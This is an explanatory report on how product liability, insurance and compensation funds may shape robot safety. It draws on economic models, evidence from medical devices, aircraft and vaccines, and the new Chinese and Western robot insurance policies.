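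Research differs from speed limits because a company pays for it once and can then use the result in every robot. Courts also have difficulty judging whether a company did enough of it. A court can see that a robot lacked a collision filter that rivals were using, but it would struggle to say that the maker should have spent another $5 million looking for something nobody had invented.

Strict liability avoids that question. Suppose a maker has already fitted the limits and could find a way to prevent the remaining $600 of harm per robot for $100. Under strict liability, it would save $500 on each robot. Under negligence, it already owes nothing for those accidents, so using the new method would cost it $100 and save it nothing. This is the best economic argument for making the maker pay for the losses that remain when everyone has been careful.

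Guerra and colleagues model the expected accident cost as (wz/r)p(x, y)L, where r is research spending, w is how much people use the robot, z is how much bystanders are exposed to it, and x and y are the care that users and bystanders take. Doubling research spending halves the expected loss. Suppose that $10 million of research leaves $10 million of accident losses, for a total of $20 million. Spending $5 million would leave losses of $20 million, and spending $20 million would leave $5 million, so either choice would raise the total to $25 million. A maker that expected to pay all the losses would spend the ideal $10 million, but one that expected to pay only a quarter of them would spend $5 million.

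Strict liability can lose its advantage if it applies only when a product malfunctions. Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that developers write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash", so every failure departs from what the developer intended and counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax". If a maker that added speed and force limits had to pay for every accident they failed to prevent, its total cost would be $1,200. If victims of robots without limits had to prove a design defect and only half succeeded, leaving the limits out would cost the maker $1,000. Strict liability can therefore discourage makers from adding safety measures unless it also covers robots without them.

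None of these rules fully rewards safety research that competitors can copy. Suppose a better way to detect toddlers would cost $5 million to develop and would save the developer $3 million in accident costs and its rivals $6 million. Even a strictly liable company would not pay for it unless it could charge the rivals, for example through a patent. The proposal by Guerra and colleagues has the same problem, which their model doesn't capture because it includes only one manufacturer. Punitive damages would increase the developer's own savings but would not reward it for preventing accidents involving its rivals' robots.

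Negligence gives companies less reason to discover a safety measure but a strong reason to adopt one once it exists. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry had not fitted them. Similarly, once one maker had shown that a cheap toddler detector worked, other makers would look careless without it. A strictly liable company would also have a financial reason to adopt the detector if it expected to pay for most of its accidents.

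Subsidizing safety research is more practical than subsidizing the countless uses of a robot. A government can fund public tests of how robots behave around children, or offer a prize for a better detector, without deciding what every task is worth. These subsidies would fit well with strict liability, which would give each maker a reason to use the results.

Developers must also be willing to share what they find. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating or disclosing risks, because a damaging test result may be shown to a jury. Strict liability reduces this problem for ordinary compensation, since the victim no longer has to show what the developer knew, but the test result could still support a claim for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough, and wants the government or independent experts to have the power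 to check that developers look for dangers and address them before anyone is hurt.

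## What have liability and insurance done to safety in practice?

The economic models predict that companies will spend more on safety if they expect to pay for injuries. Nobody appears to have tested this on robots, which have produced too few injuries and lawsuits to study. The closest evidence, from medical devices, light aircraft and large manufacturers, suggests that liability can make products safer, but that very high or unpredictable costs can drive useful companies out of a market. Insurance also matters because it determines how much of the cost a company bears, and robot insurance is still new.

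### Do lawsuits lead to safer products?

The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared the liability insurance costs of large American manufacturers in the 1980s with their research spending. Companies with higher liability costs tended to spend a larger share of their sales on research. For an average company, Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability costs raised this share by 15%. At very high liability costs, the effect reversed and companies did less research.

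In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), Viscusi looks back at this data and warns that cause and effect are hard to separate, because a company with complicated, risky products may simply need more insurance and more research. The study also measured research, not injuries. Viscusi thinks courts are too hostile to new technology, and cites work by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that links limits on lawsuits to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths in American states between 1981 and 2000. They argue that liability raises the price of products that improve safety, so people buy fewer of them. That argument could apply to a robot waiter, but only once someone has shown that it spills less soup than a human waiter.

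Medical devices provide better evidence on safety itself. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced a total of 37 mass litigations, which combined 215,483 individual cases. During a litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the sued companies introduced new products in the affected category about 40% less often. Their rivals in that category also slowed, but by less. Product introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the sued companies' patenting never fell.

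Devices introduced after the lawsuits had fewer reports of harm than earlier devices, and the reported harm was less severe. Judging by the text of their patents, the companies also seemed to shift their research towards safety. Bad publicity and pressure from regulators may explain some of the improvement, but this is the most direct evidence here that lawsuits can make products safer.

A robot start-up might not survive a seven-year slowdown. A large device company can keep launching heart valves while it defends its hip implants, but a company with one general-purpose humanoid has nothing else to sell. However, the robot company can improve robots it has already sold by updating their software, so a lawsuit could lead it to make those robots safer before it releases a new model.

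Lawsuits depend on people finding out about injuries. Galasso and Luo found that public access to reports of harm significantly affected litigation. The US medical regulator had kept some of these reports in a hidden database for years. The public mostly learns of injuries by robots in cafés and shops through news reports and phone videos, so the threat of lawsuits may be weaker for robot makers than it was for medical device companies.

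### When a large supplier leaves the market

Liability can also affect safety and innovation through a company's suppliers. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its implants. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers then began withdrawing from the whole implant market, including from customers whose products had caused no trouble.

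*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, whose makers had other reasons to stop inventing. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell at American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. That difference supports the explanation that companies patented less because they lost access to materials, rather than because they lost interest in implants.

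The suppliers themselves did not invent less, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing the devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the harm some of them might have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, but the study did not establish how much of the recovery was due to the exemption.

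This finding probably applies to robots better than any other in this literature. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small companies that could go bankrupt, and they name AI and robotics as natural examples. Many robot makers are start-ups that buy models from much larger companies. Suppose a model developer earns $200 a year from each of 5,000 robots, or $1 million a year. A single $10 million judgment would equal ten years of that income, and a developer with billions in other revenue might stop supplying robot makers.

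Robot makers have more alternatives than implant makers had. They can download an open model or train their own, and a model developer that stays in the market can charge more or require its customers to carry insurance. But a robot maker that loses access to the best model may switch to one that is worse at detecting people, so a developer's withdrawal could make robots more dangerous as well as slow innovation.

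However, copying the 1998 exemption would be a mistake. Unlike a polymer, which has no role in where an implant is placed, a model determines how a robot moves. Exempting every model developer would release from liability the company best able to correct those movements. The American rule on component suppliers is already a more careful compromise, because it does not protect a developer whose own model is defective.

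### What happened when aircraft makers lost some of their liability

Congress made a different kind of exemption for light aircraft. American sales of small private and business planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while manufacturers faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers over planes that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. Cessna and Piper soon returned to the market, and production rose. According to a draft by Helland and Tabarrok, a typical manufacturer faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s and 80 in 2001.

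The law exempts a manufacturer from liability for a plane once the plane turns 18. The manufacturer can't redesign the plane at that point, so any sudden change in accidents at that age must come from its owners and pilots. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was exempt. A draft of the paper used a sample of 20,000 aircraft observed between 1982 and 2003.

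Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the published effect as a fall of about 13.6%. Owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. They apparently took more care because they knew that they or their families could no longer sue the manufacturer.

The experiment does not show that robots would be safer if their makers were exempt from liability. It held the aircraft's design constant, so it could not test whether liability leads manufacturers to design better planes. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful, because they may die in a crash. The café's owner lacks that reason, since the person scalded would be somebody else.

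According to AVweb's *GARA*, the liability exemption Congress gave aircraft makers does not cover injuries to people who were not aboard, such as someone on the ground. A law limiting robot makers' liability could similarly distinguish people who chose to use a robot from people who happened to be near it.

The age limit also makes less sense for a machine that its maker can still update. A cut-off is easier to justify once updates have stopped, provided someone else with money or insurance then becomes responsible for the robot.

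### How much does liability add for bystanders?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. Customers avoid products that they know to be dangerous, and regulators set safety standards. Liability is useful only if it adds something to these pressures, and in the three industries that researchers had studied, they found no sign of a measurable improvement:

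- **Light aircraft.** The industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but fatal accident rates did not fall any faster than before.
- **Cars.** John Graham found essentially no effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988.
- **Vaccines.** Lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to 217, and the vaccine stayed the same.

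Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence is much too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. Planes and vaccines are unusual products. A plane's manufacturer has to prevent crashes for the plane to be any use, and a vaccine's manufacturer has few alternative designs. The studies also measured the effects of making liability stricter, and none tested what happens when injured customers cannot sue at all. Goldberg and Zipursky add that lawsuits help to uncover dangers, so removing them would also weaken the pressure that customers and regulators put on manufacturers. They also believe that someone wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker to account, whatever the effect on accident rates.

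Both sides cite Graham's five case studies of vehicle safety problems. Polinsky and Shavell emphasise that liability was never necessary for an improvement, and that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. Goldberg and Zipursky emphasise that liability contributed to most of the improvements and sometimes brought them sooner. These findings are compatible. If a robot maker would have fitted a collision filter anyway, a lawsuit that made it do so two years earlier would still have prevented injuries during those two years.

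The disagreement matters much less for the café visitor than for the café. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers rather than customers. They also rely on regulation to fill the gap, but American rules for consumer robots are still unfinished. Their doubts about liability apply better to an owner who is hurt by a popular home robot and could have read its reviews before buying.

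### How insurance can reward safer robots

A company with liability insurance pays a premium instead of most of the damages it owes, so the policy's terms can affect its daily decisions more than negligence law does. Insurers can influence safety through premiums, exclusions, inspections and deductibles (the part of each claim that the company pays itself).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the café's robot scalds one customer every five years at an average cost of $40,000, and that lids costing $700 a year would prevent half of these injuries. The lids would prevent $4,000 of harm a year, so they are worth buying. But if the café is fully insured at a fixed price, the lids save the café nothing. With a $5,000 deductible, they save it $500 a year, which is still less than they cost. If the insurer also takes $1,000 a year off the premium of any café that uses lids, the café gains $800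 a year. The insurer gains too, because it expects to pay $3,500 less in claims each year.

The insurer also has to check that the staff use the lids, so inspection can matter as much as price. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, built its business on sending engineers to inspect the boilers it covered, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. Similarly, an insurer could test whether a robot stops for people before covering it, and test it again after a major update.

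Exclusions are a cruder way to encourage safety. An insurer might refuse to pay for any injury that happens while the robot is carrying an uncovered hot liquid. A careful manager would then buy lids. But if the manager never reads the policy, the exclusion makes nobody safer, and the café may be unable to compensate an injured visitor.

Robots should eventually be easier to insure well than human waiters. *When the metal colleague gives a shove* (2026), by the German insurer ERGO, suggests using the data that robots continuously record to assess risks and investigate claims. There is some evidence from car insurance that monitoring can change behaviour. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers became about 30% safer while an American insurer monitored them in return for a possible discount. A robot's near misses could similarly affect the café's premium before anyone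 was hurt.

Insurers have more difficulty with the shared errors that ERGO also warns about, such as a faulty update. An insurer usually limits the total it will pay in a year. If a maker's policy had a limit of $10 million and an update led to 500 scalds costing $40,000 each, the policy would cover only half of the $20 million loss. The limit keeps the insurer solvent, but it leaves victims least protected in the kind of accident unique to robots.

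### The robot policies on sale in China

Three of China's largest insurers, Ping An, CPIC and PICC, launched robot cover after September 2025, according to *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* (An, 2025). Some policies pay for damage to the robot, and others pay for injuries to third parties, such as bystanders. *Insuring Humanoid Robots* (Xue, 2026), an article in China Securities Journal, describes cover that also extends to research and production.

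In November 2025 a university business incubator in Hubei province bought the province's first humanoid robot insurance policy, covering two 60-kilogram robots it planned to share with universities and small companies. It paid about 5,000 yuan ($707) a year for each robot, and the policy pays up to 500,000 yuan, as EHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) reports. The premium is therefore about 1% of the maximum payout. This is a poor measure of the real risk, because the policy also covers damage to the robots, which are expected to fall over and hit things during testing.

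PICC paid the country's first claim under such a policy on 17 April 2026. A Shanghai rental platform received 5,976.87 yuan (less than $900) after one of its robots fell over during use. Zhao and Pan report that other payments followed. The first payment apparently compensated a business for a damaged machine, so it shows that the insurer will pay, but not how it would handle a claim for an injured child.

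Few companies have bought cover for injuries. An employee of one insurer told Hu that the insurer deals mainly with leading robot makers. Rental companies are keener than others to insure against injuries to third parties, because they want to pass on the risk. Even so, not many have done it, although China had about 153,000 businesses connected with robot rental in April 2026.

Pricing is the main difficulty. The insurer's employee said the company negotiates most policies individually because it has no settled standards, and that robots do so many different jobs that blame and losses are hard to assess. The lawyer Luo Sikai told Hu that insurers have almost no past claims to learn from, each generation of robots differs greatly from the last, and makers may not want to share their data. An insurer with so little data cannot tell which robots deserve a discount.

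Inspection can improve safety before insurers have enough data to set precise prices. When PICC insured the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, it placed a team at the venue to follow the events, warn of risks and inspect accidents, according to Xue. A café paying 5,000 yuan a year is unlikely to get that much attention, but an insurer could inspect one robot model thoroughly and apply the results to every café that leased it.

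### What American and European policies leave out

An American café would normally rely on general liability insurance to cover injuries to customers, but insurers may be withdrawing some of this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One clause excludes only claims such as defamation, but another also excludes claims for bodily injury.

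These clauses might not exclude a scald, because they concern systems that create content, such as text, images or code. A planner that writes out the steps of a task arguably creates content, but an action model that outputs positions for a robot's hand fits that description less well. American courts generally interpret an ambiguous exclusion in the customer's favour, so the café might win, but the visitor could wait years for the outcome. A café leasing a robot should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers injuries the robot causes.

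W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for any use of AI. Berkley wrote it for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes, so it matters more to a robot maker's board than to an injured customer. European insurers do not appear to have adopted a comparable standard exclusion. ERGO expects insurers to develop new robot policies that cover both product and cyber risks.

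Robot companies can also buy specialist cover. Koop, an American insurance business, has offered liability policies designed for robotics companies, and Munich Re has insured businesses against AI that performs worse than promised. Munich Re's type of policy mainly protects the company that paid for the AI. The café should look for a policy that covers bodily injury to third parties, including injuries caused by software errors and by updates the café did not choose.

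### Would compulsory insurance make robots safer?

Car insurance shows that governments can make nearly everyone carry cover, but how much victims receive depends on how much cover the law requires. The EU requires at least €1.3 million for each injured person or €6.45 million for each accident, while California requires $30,000 per person. If the visitor in the earlier example had no other source of money, a robot policy with California's minimum would pay a tenth of the $300,000, and one with the $100,000 per machine that Arizona requires for delivery robots would pay a third.

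About one in seven American drivers has no insurance. An insurance requirement should be easier to enforce for robots, because there are fewer of them and most depend on a connection to their maker. A government could require the maker to check that a robot is insured before activating it.

The effect of car insurance on safety is less encouraging. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them made insurance compulsory. They found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care. They also found that deaths rose by about 6% in states that adopted no-fault laws, which limited injured people's right to sue careless drivers.

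Those results count against cheap, flat-rate cover for robots. Premiums that reflected each robot's risk could still encourage care, but insurers cannot yet price robots that accurately, so compulsory cover introduced now would do more to compensate victims than to improve safety. Governments could make it do more for safety by requiring makers to share accident data with insurers.

Compulsory insurance pays only what the insured person owes. Germany required insurance for e-scooters well before the Bundestag made their keepers strictly liable in 2026. Until then, a pedestrian who could not prove the rider was careless could lose the claim even though the scooter was insured. A café visitor injured by a robot would have the same problem if a country required cafés to insure their robots but left them liable only for carelessness.

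A compensation fund can fill some of these gaps. European countries have funds for people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and a similar fund could pay someone knocked down by a delivery robot that nobody can trace. It could also pay when the robot's maker and insurer are both insolvent.

A compensation fund is more likely to weaken safety when it replaces injury claims than when it backs them up. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines through a federal scheme, funded by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The tax does not rise if one manufacturer's vaccine causes more injuries. That may be acceptable for vaccines, because a regulator approves each one and there are few ways to redesign them. Robot makers have many more choices about speed, sensors and training, so a flat levy on every robot would reward the maker that spent least on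 safety. A fund could avoid this by recovering its payments from the responsible company or by charging makers according to their injury records.

### Have robot makers changed their designs because of liability?

The clearest design restriction on a current home robot is in 1X Technologies' NEO. The company has deliberately limited the robot's ability to handle heavy, sharp or hot objects, according to Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026). A restriction like that would have prevented the café accident, because the robot would not have picked up the soup.

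Nothing published shows that 1X set these limits because it feared lawsuits. Hill Dickinson, a law firm, presents them as a safety measure and a sign of caution about releasing robots early. Concern for its reputation could explain 1X's decision just as well, since few families would buy a home robot after seeing one burn a child. The robot may also not yet handle the restricted objects well enough. If 1X lifts the limits when the robot's skills improve, while the company's liability stays the same, that would suggest skill was the main reason.

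Other changes have more obvious causes. Regulators caused two of them. In December 2023 Tesla strengthened the warnings in its Autopilot software on about two million cars after an investigation by the American road safety regulator. Hu reports that a district of Beijing is testing an approval scheme for commercial robot shows, under which officials monitor the robots, place safety staff at the venue and use electronic fences to keep the robots inside the performance area. The quick reprogramming of the assembly line after Wanda Holbrook's death was probably a response to the accident itself, although the people involved may well have expected a lawsuit.

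There is better evidence that liability affects the people who operate robots. Some Chinese rental companies now check the floor, the layout and the movement of people before accepting a booking, and keep an employee ready throughout the show to stop the robot. Zhao and Pan say the companies take these precautions to avoid disputes and reduce their business risk. That risk includes having to pay for injuries, but also having to repair an expensive robot after a fall.

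Older research suggests that liability can influence product design too. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large American manufacturers. Liability influenced their design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, but it often gave them no clear idea of what to change. A robot maker could likewise learn from a large verdict over a scald that it should be more careful, but not whether to slow the robot down, retrain the model or stop having the robot serve soup.

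To show that liability had changed a robot's design, a researcher would need something like an internal memo explaining that a speed limit was set to reduce legal claims, or an insurer's demand for such a limit. Comparing the same robot in countries with different liability rules could also help. The EU's new product liability rules take effect only six weeks before the Machinery Regulation, so if European robots become slower or more cautious in 2027, it will be very hard to tell whether their makers were worried about injury lawsuits or about the safety authorities.
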